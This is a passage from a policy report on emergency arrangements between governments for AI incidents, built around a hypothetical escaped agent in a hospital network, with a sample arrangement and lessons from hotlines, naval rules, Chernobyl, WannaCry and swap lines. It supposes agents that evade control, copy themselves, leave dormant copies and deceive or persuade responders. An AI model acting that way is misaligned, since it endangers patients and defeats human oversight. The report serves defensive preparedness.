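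Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from adversarial incidents. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, he recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic interruptions that engineers prepare beforehand and can quickly reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, the AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to the response. For such incidents, he recommends deliberate escalation, with a person authorising each step. He judges that circuit-breakers are possible now and politically easy to adopt, whereas the escalatory measures need authorisation at the national-security level.

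This distinction is hard to apply in the first hours, because the hospital's technicians see the same odd logins and altered files whether the agent is badly configured or trying to evade them. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it offers little help in telling the two apart. A default action should therefore make sense in both cases. Suspending one agent or cutting off the server it runs on would qualify, but shutting down a region's network would not, and few governments would let that happen by default.

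Defaults also differ in what happens when someone doesn't reply. A mild default lets an official send a request if her superior doesn't answer, while a strong one treats the other side's silence as consent. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have domestic powers that take effect automatically under stated conditions, including powers to demand data quickly and to temporarily restrict AI systems. They would subject these powers to judicial limits and strict transparency, since a government could misuse them.

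### The first call

The named contact should be a desk with a staff rota, because an individual may be on holiday or change jobs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. Someone without that training might log the hospital's report as an ordinary cyberattack and not pass it on until after the weekend.

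Existing texts set widely different deadlines for a notice. The first four in this table apply to companies reporting to authorities and come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The last applies to governments and comes from the binding agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

| Text | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
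| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Another party raises a concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |

Scher and colleagues call their timetable aggressive, which is true for a dispute over compliance, but even 24 hours is slow when an agent is rewriting a medication database. The deadlines are long partly because a formal report has to contain so much. A crisis arrangement can avoid this problem by splitting the notice in two. The caller gives a few facts within the hour, leaving gaps where nobody knows the answer yet, and a written report follows.

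Drafters should also decide in advance which facts the caller may give. Where competition discourages companies from sharing information, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or aggregated reports. Such reports help people learn from incidents, but nobody can stop an agent without knowing which one it is. The arrangement therefore needs a short list of details officials may always share, such as network addresses and account names, and another of details they may always withhold. It can borrow the no-blame principle that aviation investigators follow when they examine near misses.

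### Standing down, rehearsal and review

Somebody also has to decide when the emergency is over. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the incident from spreading, and "threat neutralization", which removes its source. He insists that responders finish neutralization before they relax containment, because otherwise they return to the conditions in which the incident began. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other machines or persuade someone to let it back in. This risk is a reason not to give the company sole authority to declare the incident over, since it loses money every hour its agent stays off.

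Several proposals call for rehearsal. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, which officials would use to correct their plans. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends tabletop exercises with companies and non-profit groups, a review after each incident, and work with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond in real time. A rehearsal of the hospital arrangement could be as simple as calling the number at three in the morning.

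### Authorising a machine's actions in advance

Whoever sets a default action decides before knowing the facts of the case. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers how a person can do this responsibly for autonomous weapons. Some of these systems act faster than people can follow, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Devitt proposes that a commander write an "advance control directive" before deployment, stating what the system may do and under which conditions. The commander would accept responsibility for the result.

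She lists nine items the directive could include. It would describe the system, the conditions the system needs and the missions it may carry out. It would set out the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and records for a later review.

The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance care directives in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that these directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in unforeseen ways. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, which may be easier to plan for. Nobody has shown this in practice. Devitt uses Australia as a case study, but notes that the country had not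 committed to the concept.

Devitt's most useful point for crisis arrangements is that an authorisation should be well informed. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient had good information and several serious conversations with experts. Devitt would have commanders work through simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, before they sign. An official who authorises the suspension of hospital agents should likewise have seen what happens to a ward when its scheduling system stops, so that they understand the effects of what they are approving.

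Devitt assumes that a system under an advance directive cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised, but an escaped agent has already done something its operator did not authorise. An advance directive therefore suits the responders' own automatic tools, such as a circuit-breaker that isolates a server without waiting for a person, but does not protect against an agent that ignores it.

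### Verify, inform, do not reply

Astronomers have had non-binding rules for dealing with an unknown intelligence since 1989. These are the protocols for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) traces their history. A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, produced the original declaration. It added a draft on replying to a signal in 1995 and adopted a shorter version of the declaration in 2010. The academy announced a further revision on 5 June 2026 (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

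The order of steps has stayed much the same. Whoever finds a possible signal checks it first, ideally with other organisations using different instruments. If the finding holds up, the discoverer promptly tells the public, other scientists and the United Nations. Nobody sends a reply until after international consultations. Cooper (2026) points out in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the protocols have no legal standing. Institutions do not sign them either, because the drafters wanted the rules to belong to the whole research community.

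No confirmed detection has ever tested the protocols, so their long life shows that scientists can maintain such rules, but not that they work. The closest they came to a test was a candidate signal called BLC-1, which turned out to be radio interference from Earth. Garrett told Cooper that the story reached *The Guardian* before the research appeared in *Nature*. He also expects that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer who is looking for something else and may never have read the protocols. An AI arrangement has the same problem if the person who notices the agent is a hospital technician, who may not have read the arrangement either.

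The September 2025 draft of the protocols that Garrett and colleagues published still defers the procedure for consulting on a reply to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement", 36 years after the original declaration. Astronomers can tolerate that delay, but if an AI arrangement left a comparable gap, the first incident might occur before the gap was filled.

The analogy with AI fails on urgency and ownership. A signal from a distant star does no damage while astronomers check it, so they can verify it before informing others. An AI agent in a hospital network may do harm every minute, so the first call has to go out while the facts are still uncertain. As for ownership, no company built the distant transmitter or has a commercial reason to hide it, and no engineer can switch it off.

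The rule against replying carries over in a modified form. A complete ban would be self-defeating, because engineers must communicate with an escaped agent, if only to send it a stop command. But if the agent can deceive or persuade, there is good reason to limit who communicates with it and for what purpose. If five people at the hospital and the company all type instructions, some of the instructions will conflict, and one person may agree to something the agent proposes.

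### A sample arrangement

An arrangement between the two governments might read as follows. The times and intervals are illustrative.

> 1. This arrangement covers any AI agent that an operator runs from one Participant's territory and that acts on a computer system in the other's. It does not cover military systems.
> 2. Level 1 applies when a Participant has reason to suspect that an agent is acting on such a system without the owner's permission, even if nobody has suffered harm.
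> 3. Level 2 applies when technical evidence links the activity to an identified operator and that operator has not shown that the agent has stopped.
> 4. Level 3 applies when the operator has tried to stop the agent and failed, or when the agent has copied itself to machines that the operator does not control.
> 5. Each Participant intends to staff one contact desk at all hours and to test the other's number every month.
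> 6. At Level 1, the Participant that suspects the activity intends to call the other's desk within one hour. The caller gives the time of the activity, the kind of system affected, the network addresses and accounts involved, and a number for return calls. The caller may leave out any item. A written notice follows within 24 hours.
> 7. The Participants intend to use this information only to stop the agent and find out what it did. Giving notice is not an admission of fault. Notices do not include patient records, model weights or methods of detection.
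> 8. At Level 2, the operator's government intends to ask the operator to suspend the agent within one hour. The duty officer sends the request without further approval, unless a named senior official decides otherwise.
> 9. At Level 3, each Participant intends to ask companies in its territory to cut off the agent's computing power and network access.
> 10. The operator names one engineer to both desks. Only that engineer gives the agent instructions, and only to stop it or preserve evidence. Nobody bargains with the agent, and nobody relies on its account of events without checking the logs.
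> 11. These measures end when both desks agree that the agent has stopped and that no copy of it is running. If they disagree, the affected Participant may keep its own measures in place.
> 12. The Participants intend to hold two exercises a year, one of them without warning, and to review this text every six months and within 30 days of any use.
> 13. This arrangement creates no rights or obligations under international law. It does not limit what a Participant may lawfully do to protect its own systems.

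The sample has one gap in the hospital case. The agent runs on a server in a third country, but paragraph 9 covers only companies in the two Participants' territories. Unless the third country's government joins, the affected side has to resort to asking the server's owner.

### Testing the trigger

Suppose first that the alarm is false, and the strange logins come from a scheduling agent that one of the hospital's own contractors installed. At Level 1, the mistake leads only to a phone call. At Level 2, the company can't show that its agent has stopped, because the agent is running properly, so the duty officer requests a suspension and the hospital loses its appointments system. To prevent this, paragraph 3 of the sample should also exempt an operator who shows that the agent had permission.

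A broad trigger catches more real incidents than a narrow one but produces more false alarms. The right breadth depends on the action the trigger sets off. An action that costs C and would prevent a loss of L in a real incident is worth taking when the probability that the incident is real exceeds C/L. For a hypothetical loss of €10 million, a call that costs €1,000 in staff time is worth making when the probability exceeds 0.01%. Suspending one agent at a cost of €100,000 requires a probability above 1%, and shutting down the company's main product at a cost of €5 million requires one above 50%. A single trigger for all three actions would be too narrow for the call or too broad for the shutdown, which is why the sample requires more evidence at each successive level. The formula somewhat overstates the value of the call, because a call doesn't stop an incident by itself and staff who have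 answered fifty false alarms may be slow to believe the next one.

Even if the developer knows its agent has escaped and says nothing, the sample still works if the hospital notices, because Level 1 requires only a suspicion and either side can call. But if the agent copies records without leaving obvious traces, nobody calls. Better drafting wouldn't fix this, because the two governments can't report what they don't know. They would need help from domestic law. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. A cloud provider that notices unusual traffic could also report it, if it knows about the desk.

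The hardest test for the sample is a deliberate attack presented as an accident. The company's government, or a group it shelters, sends the agent into the hospital network, then rings the contact desk to apologise for a malfunction. The call might be meant to delay retaliation, or to learn how much the hospital has found. The sample limits the damage partly because its trigger ignores intent, so the affected side can demand suspension without first settling whether the story is true. That side may also defend its own network throughout, and it need not stand down on the other side's word. If the agent continues after the company claims to have suspended it, the affected government has reason to doubt the claim.

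The first notice can still expose the affected side. Paragraph 6 asks that side to name the accounts it has found, and an attacker could abandon those and keep using the others. The affected side is allowed to omit them, but in a genuine accident the company's engineers need those details to find the agent. The duty officer has to choose within the hour, probably before anyone knows whether the incident is an attack or an accident. Two governments that suspect each other will tend to withhold the details, so their arrangement will save less time than the same text would between allies.

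## Case histories from military, nuclear and cyber emergencies

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the two governments in the hospital case might, yet they set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in 1963 and used it during a war four years later. A single case like this can show that a quick exchange between rivals is possible, and it can disprove a general claim, such as that a government with a hotline will always answer it. It can't show how the same crisis would have gone without the arrangement. The closest substitute is a comparison with a similar crisis from before the arrangement existed, which is possible for this hotline.

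### Eleven hours in 1962, one hour in 1967

In October 1962 the US discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war with no direct line between their leaders. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the telegram that carried the letter, shows that a messenger delivered it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 pm, which was 9:43 am in Washington, and that it reached the White House at 9:15 pm, eleven and a half hours later. The embassy had to translate the letter first, but the telegram is marked 7 pm, so translation may account for only about the first two hours.

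Both leaders avoided the delay by using public broadcasts. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet leadership feared an invasion of Cuba and broadcast its next offer by radio on 27 October rather than wait for translation and the telegraph. A day later Kennedy replied to another broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Radio was quick, but it made every offer public, which makes it harder for leaders to concede anything. It didn't prevent confusion either. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers were trying to establish whether Khrushchev had sent his letter before or after a contradictory message to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general.

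Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct line to a 1958 proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin. The US and Soviet governments both included a link in their 1962 disarmament proposals, but the talks stalled. After the Cuban crisis the US proposed it as a separate measure, and six months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) setting up the link.

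The 1963 memorandum of understanding that set up the direct communications link was almost certainly binding, despite its title. The State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* (1963) shows that it uses "shall" throughout, entered into force on signature, and was printed in the US government's treaty series. It took effect without a Senate vote, so in US terms it was an executive agreement. The best-known emergency channel is therefore evidence for preparing in advance, but it offers little support for making such arrangements non-binding.

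Most of the memorandum deals with equipment. A telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with teleprinters that could print it. Each government promised to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The designers had considered a telephone but, according to Simon and Simon, preferred text because a call carried a greater risk of emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation.

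The two governments set up the link "for use in time of emergency" without agreeing on what would trigger its use. The US had argued beforehand that listing every such situation was neither necessary nor desirable.

The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first test on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A message from the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 am, the first substantive message on the line according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. A note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) records that Johnson approved his answer at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow received it at 8:59, an hour after Kosygin's message had arrived.

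| Message | What the interval covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev to Kennedy, 26 October 1962 | Delivery to the US embassy until receipt at the White House, including translation | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| Johnson to Kosygin, 5 June 1967 | Johnson's approval until receipt in Moscow, without translation | 12 minutes |
| Kosygin to Johnson, 8 June 1967 | Time on the message until a rough translation | 40 minutes |
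| Johnson to Kosygin, 6 June 1967 | Time on the message until Kosygin's reply | More than 8 hours |

The 40-minute figure comes from the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of US documents. Adding it to the 12 minutes makes the comparison with 1962 fair, because both totals then include translation. A message took a little under an hour, compared with eleven and a half hours in 1962. The hotline may not account for the full difference, because both governments had five years to improve their other communications, but a reduction of several hours per message is hard to explain without it.

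### Fast messages and slow governments

The long delay of 6 June had little to do with the line itself. That morning Johnson proposed that both governments support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile his UN ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which surprised and delighted the Americans. Nathaniel Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, thought the Russians had "a communications problem". Thompson thought that Kosygin by then wanted to get away from the resolution, and that the US would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal.

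Simon and Simon find that Moscow had in fact authorised Fedorenko to accept the shorter text if he could get nothing better. But they agree that communications were a problem. Messages between Moscow and its mission in New York were slower than the hotline, and a deputy foreign minister eventually rang New York on an open line, ignoring the usual security precautions. Kosygin's message that morning had gone out about ten hours after the Soviet leadership agreed on its content.

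Two days later the line worked much better. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that US aircraft were on their way to it. Without that notice, Soviet commanders might have taken the planes for an American intervention in the war. Moscow passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson it had done so. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line. Johnson's message resembles the first call in the hospital case, because he gave a few facts about an emergency before the other side could misread what it saw.

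On 10 June Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply 42 minutes later, and the two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The crisis then eased, but the speed of the exchange only partly explains why. Simon and Simon give much of the credit to level-headed decisions in Washington. Davis also noted that tension fell after televised proceedings at the UN showed that Israel considered the ceasefire to be in effect.

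Speed can also leave leaders with less information. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out over lunch how the US would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders' exchange had moved on before the lunch took place.

Simon and Simon point out that neither side used the hotline from 12 May to 4 June, the three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled UN troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The two sides had not agreed on when they would use it, so neither broke a promise. Simon and Simon also suspect that Kosygin's first message was a diversion, drafted before the fighting started. It was vague, showed no urgency, and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria were already in the war. They concede that the surviving evidence cannot establish Soviet intentions. If they are right, the first substantive message on the hotline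 was meant to deceive, much like the false apology that might follow a deliberate attack on the hospital.

### The call nobody answers

The US and China have had less success. In 1998 they agreed on a direct telephone link between their presidents and on regular talks between their defence ministries about safety at sea. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US embassy for many hours, despite the 1998 agreements. China released the crew after eleven days, once the US had sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

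An earlier conversation might not have shortened those eleven days by much. The governments disagreed about who had caused the collision and whether the plane had any right to be there, and the 1998 channels did not settle either question. Chinese officials may also have been waiting to learn what had happened, or for their leaders to decide on a position, and a duty officer who isn't allowed to say anything has a reason not to answer the phone.

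China suspended its hotline with the US in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little afterwards, and their militaries were still working on crisis communication in November 2026. China gave up a channel that might have protected its own forces, which suggests that it valued the protest more. It may also have thought that a reliable channel encourages the US to take more risks near China's coast.

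These cases seriously weaken the claim that agreeing on contacts in advance saves time. The channel disappeared because relations were bad, and bad relations also make a military crisis more likely. An average over the calls that governments answered would therefore overstate how much a hotline helps in the worst crises.

Drafters can't make anyone pick up, but they can decide what happens next. The sample arrangement has no such rule, and it could gain one:

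> If a desk does not acknowledge a call within 30 minutes, the calling Participant sends the information to the other Participant's embassy. It may also contact the operator directly and block the agent's access to systems in its own territory.

The affected government could probably take these steps anyway, but with advance agreement its officials wouldn't spend hours debating whether to wait, and the other government would already have accepted that the steps are not hostile. Keeping a technical desk separate from political and military channels also helps. A government that wants to protest can then suspend a meeting of generals and keep the engineers' line open, although it could still suspend both.

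### Rules for encounters at sea

Rules for how each side should behave can work without a call between them. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, sometimes collided, and practised attacks on each other. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

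The agreement was binding and entered into force on signature, without a Senate vote, only about seven months after the navies opened formal talks. Naval officers on both sides came to regard it as a success, and serious incidents became less common. It is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed, because relations between the two governments were improving at the same time. There is also no response time to compare, since the rules aim to prevent emergencies rather than shorten them. At most, they save the minutes a captain would spend guessing what an approaching ship intends.

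Rules agreed in advance do not help if one ship approaches another intentionally. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, although both navies knew the rules. The American ships were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

In April 2014 the navies of 21 countries around the Pacific, including the US and China, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which is explicitly non-binding. It gives ships common signals and phrases and advises captains to avoid provocative acts, such as pointing weapons at another vessel. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer nevertheless came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef. The code also doesn't cover coastguards and fishing fleets, which cause many of the confrontations in the South China Sea.

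Comparing the code with the 1972 agreement does not support the idea that non-binding texts are quicker to conclude. Navies had discussed versions of the code for more than a decade, and China had objected to it in 2012. The comparison is partly unfair because 21 navies have more to settle than two. Still, it suggests that the number of parties and their political relations can matter more than legal form.

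Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the naval model to autonomous military systems in a 2021 CNAS paper. They proposed an agreement on incidents involving such systems, to reduce the risk that a machine's unexpected move would start a conflict. When an uncrewed boat cuts across a destroyer's bow, the captain can't tell whether someone ordered the manoeuvre or the software made an error. Rules could require the boat to signal that it has no crew, respond predictably to warnings, and identify an office that can reach its operator.

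Autonomous systems would make some of these rules easier to keep, since programmers could write them into the software. But a rival navy can't inspect that software, and delegates at an annual meeting can't question a boat about how it interpreted an incident. The naval rules of 1972 also assume that both sides can see each other. An AI agent in a hospital network has no visible markings such as a flag, so responders would still have to do most of the work of identifying it.

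### Permission to board

Some emergency actions are illegal without another state's consent, and a non-binding promise to cooperate may not authorise them. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The US then released the cargo because it found no legal ground to seize it.

The following May the US launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. By September 2003 eleven countries had agreed on a non-binding statement of principles. Under it, participants intend to share information quickly, search suspect ships in their own waters, and consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. The US also negotiated binding agreements with individual flag states, starting with Liberia in February 2004. These set out whom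 to contact and how to ask for permission to board.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's non-binding principles took less than four months to agree, and the first binding boarding agreement followed about five months later. This modestly favours the non-binding form, although the binding agreement was not slow either. In October 2003 a German shipowner diverted the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to an Italian port for inspection. American officials later disagreed about whether the initiative deserved the credit. Close allies had good intelligence and a cooperative owner, and might have done the same without it.

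Governments facing an AI incident could divide the work in a similar way. A request to suspend an agent needs no special permission, so a non-binding text is enough. If one government wants to enter a server in another's territory and delete the agent, its officials will want firm legal consent first.

### Five months after Chernobyl, seven years before Kigali

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued non-binding guidelines on nuclear accidents before the Chernobyl disaster. One set, from 1984, covered mutual assistance. Another, from 1985, covered which events states should report and what information they should exchange if radioactive material might cross a border.

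The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and Swedish officials began asking where it came from. The Soviet government published a short announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion. By then, neighbouring countries had been exposed to the fallout without warning.

The guidelines evidently did not produce a prompt notice, possibly because they were voluntary. Secrecy is another possible reason. The Soviet authorities were also slow to tell their own citizens, and a government that withholds information from its own public may ignore a treaty as well. The accident shows that publishing guidance is not enough to make a state use it, but it doesn't show that a binding rule would have worked.

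Governments moved unusually fast after the Chernobyl explosion. In September 1986, five months later, they adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance. The notification convention entered into force in October. It needed the consent of only three states, a lower threshold than that of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The guidelines probably helped government experts draft both conventions in about four weeks in the summer of 1986, because they gave the experts existing texts on the same subjects to work from. But Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the agreement to the IAEA providing a place to negotiate and the disaster exposing a threat no one could ignore. The guidelines may have saved some weeks of drafting, but they don't explain why governments that had been content with voluntary advice in 1985 wanted treaties a year later.

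The Kigali Amendment also suggests that having a draft ready does not by itself make agreement quick. The first proposals for this amendment on refrigerants dated from 2009, but governments did not adopt it until October 2016. After Chernobyl, it took five months to get from the political shock to a treaty. Drafts existed in advance in both cases, so they can't account for the difference. Informal discussions may have helped at Kigali. Wilkinson and colleagues mention that countries held them alongside the formal negotiations and could explore positions there without committing themselves.

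### WannaCry and the missing advice

Cyber emergencies are closer to the hospital case. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files of infected computers and demanded payment. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, it affected over 34% of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and cost the service £92 million.

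No international arrangement governed the response. Private security companies and the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre led it at first, and experts shared what they knew through informal contacts. Wilkinson and colleagues call this exchange agile and effective, but they say only that the informal connections "might have" made the response faster, and there is no measured comparison.

An independent researcher stopped the spread that same evening by registering an internet address that the program checked, which worked as an off switch. Nobody had planned this, and it didn't require a minister's decision or knowledge of who had launched the attack, which governments later attributed to a group linked to North Korea. The spread therefore ended quickly more because of a weakness in the program and a skilled volunteer than because of preparation. Microsoft had also released a fix for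 the underlying flaw two months earlier, so hospitals that had installed it were at much less risk.

Inside the NHS, information moved less quickly. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived early enough. Shutting down a hospital's systems can mean cancelled operations and diverted ambulances. Experts in different organisations were exchanging technical details while hospital managers didn't know whether to turn off their computers. Soviet leaders had a similar problem in 1967, when they could reach the White House in minutes but not their own ambassador in New York.

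### Where successes and failures differ

Whether an arrangement was legally binding does not distinguish the cases that went well from those that went badly. The hotline was binding, and it was useful on 8 June 1967 but unused in the three weeks before the war. Neither the binding naval agreement of 1972 nor the non-binding code that followed it prevented every dangerous encounter, since ships bumped in 1988 and nearly collided in 2018. Informal contacts seem to have worked during WannaCry, while the formal but voluntary IAEA guidelines had no visible effect on the Soviet notice.

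Whether governments used an arrangement depended more on their interests at the time. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* protected American pilots as well as Soviet commanders, and it had no downside for him. To give notice in 1986, the Soviet government would have had to admit a humiliating failure. China wanted to show its anger in 2022, and not answering the phone was an easy way to do so. An arrangement is more likely to work if the first step is in the caller's interest, which is a strong argument for the rule that giving notice is not an admission of fault.

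The cases also differ in whether the person who receives a message can act on it. Fast links between capitals saved little time when an embassy, a UN mission or a hospital was waiting for instructions. In AI incidents the delay may occur at the company, so a test call should reach the engineer who can stop the agent.

Regular use probably matters too. American and Soviet naval officers met every year whether or not anything had happened, and cyber experts deal with each other in their ordinary work. The Moscow hotline, by contrast, carried its first substantive exchange four years after its creation, and that exchange began with a mistake. Davis recorded that American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them.

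## Measured time savings in finance, disaster relief and health

The hotline comparison is based on a few messages. Central banks and aid agencies have better data on elapsed time because they record when they agree to supply money and when it arrives. Most of their arrangements deliver money or goods rather than a telephone call, which limits how far the results apply to AI incidents.

### Swap lines between central banks

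Banks outside the United States borrow and lend large sums in dollars. If the usual lenders stop supplying dollars, a bank's own central bank can't help for long, because it can't create them. A swap line lets that central bank get dollars from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Bank of Japan, for example, gets them in exchange for yen. The two central banks reverse the exchange at the same rate on an agreed date, and the Bank of Japan pays interest. Meanwhile, it lends the dollars to Japanese banks and bears the loss if they don't repay.

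Central banks negotiated the first modern swap lines in the middle of a crisis. Dollars became scarce on 9 August 2007, and the Federal Reserve announced lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank four months later, on 12 December. The Federal Reserve moved faster after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and by the end of October it had lines with 14 central banks. It let them all lapse in February 2010 and revived five of them that May. In October 2013 the central banks of the US, the euro area, the UK, Japan, Canada and Switzerland replaced their temporary lines with standing ones that have no expiry date.

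The pandemic set off another rush for dollars in March 2020. On Sunday 15 March the six banks cut the price of the swaps and added longer loans. On 19 March the Federal Reserve announced temporary lines with nine more central banks, including South Korea's. On 31 March it announced a facility to let central banks without a line borrow dollars against the US government bonds they held.

| Position in mid-March 2020 | Example | First dollars under the new measures | Days after 15 March |
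|---|---|---|---|
| Standing line | Bank of Japan | Auction on 17 March | 2 |
| No line until 19 March | Bank of Korea | Auction on 31 March | 16 |
| No line at all | Other holders of US government bonds | Facility open from 6 April | 22 |

The two-week gap between Japan and Korea comes from a fairly clean comparison, since the lender, the crisis and the type of contract were the same, but it was not an experiment. The Federal Reserve keeps standing lines with central banks that it trusts and whose commercial banks use many dollars, so Japan would probably have received dollars before Korea even without a standing line. The Bank of Korea also had large reserves of its own and may not have been in a hurry to hold an auction. The Korean currency rose sharply the day after the announcement, so Korea got part of the benefit before it received any dollars. On the other hand, the Bank of Japan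 could already draw on its line before 15 March, an advantage that the table does not count.

Comparing Korea's two swap lines with the Federal Reserve avoids some of these problems. Korea got a line 44 days after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and four days after the six central banks acted in 2020. The two intervals start from different kinds of event, and the Federal Reserve had learned in 2008 what harm a delay could do. But in 2020 both sides also had a text they had already used, even though the old line had expired ten years earlier. This makes Korea better evidence than the Kigali Amendment for keeping a draft ready.

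Swap lines are contracts that central banks make under powers they already have. No legislature ratifies them, so they are not treaties, but they are binding, because a central bank that takes dollars must return them with interest on the agreed date. They are evidence that preparation saves time, but they can't show that a non-binding text would also have saved time.

Chatham House attributes the speed of the wider response in 2008 partly to existing institutions with emergency powers to bypass the usual vetoes. It recommends building equivalents for AI before a crisis, including safety institutes and networks for technical exchange. It also warns that poorer countries were hit by the 2008 crisis too but had little say in the rules that followed. Similarly, the central banks outside the swap line arrangement waited longest.

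### The aid agencies' estimates

In 2014 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, and the World Food Programme (WFP) tried to work out how much time they saved by preparing for emergencies. Their report, UNICEF/WFP (2015), covers 49 investments in Chad, Pakistan and Madagascar, which cost $5.6 million in total. The investments included food stored near likely disasters, training for local staff and contracts with suppliers. Consultants described the same future emergency with and without each investment, and calculated the difference in response time. The estimated savings ranged from 2 to 50 days and averaged more than a week.

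Two more UN agencies joined for a second round, and WFP's *Return on Investment in Emergency Preparedness* (2017) gives the combined results. The new round added 49 investments in Myanmar, Niger and Uganda, and the consultants regrouped the original 49 into 35, for a total of 84. The mean saving was 14 days, but this comes from fewer than 84 investments, because the chart of time savings covers 57 of them, with three outliers left out.

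These savings are modelled. Nobody timed a prepared and an unprepared response to the same disaster, and the result depends heavily on what the consultants assumed about the unprepared response. Where they lacked records for supplies from abroad, they assumed that ordering and flying them in would take 14 days, though they acknowledged that delivery within three days was possible at a much higher price. If stored goods take a day to reach the disaster area, storing them saves 13 days compared with a 14-day delivery and two days compared with a three-day delivery.

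Other choices lowered the estimate. The 2017 calculation leaves out the time agencies spend appealing for funds and securing what donors have pledged, which takes three to four months according to WFP. The true saving could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 days. The agencies also had an interest in showing donors that preparation is worthwhile.

One type of investment, signing agreements with emergency clauses before a disaster, is close to a contingency arrangement. UNICEF and WFP rely on partner organisations to hand out their supplies, and without such an agreement they have to negotiate one after the disaster. They used country offices' records of past negotiations to estimate the time saved, which is a firmer basis than an assumption about air freight. But the comparison of costs and times by type of investment includes only two of these agreements.

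WFP's *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (2026) reports larger savings, averaging 25 days. Storing food locally saved 65 days, and acting on a forecast before a disaster saved 59. The study looked at different activities from the earlier studies, weighted them differently and added action on forecasts, which has one of the largest savings, so the 11-day increase in the average does not establish the improvement that WFP reports. WFP chose 19 activities from a list of 60, partly according to whether it could get data, and experts judged case by case what would have happened without them. An annex to the study describes a staging area for relief supplies that saved 7 to 14 days each time WFP used it, compared with improvised logistics.

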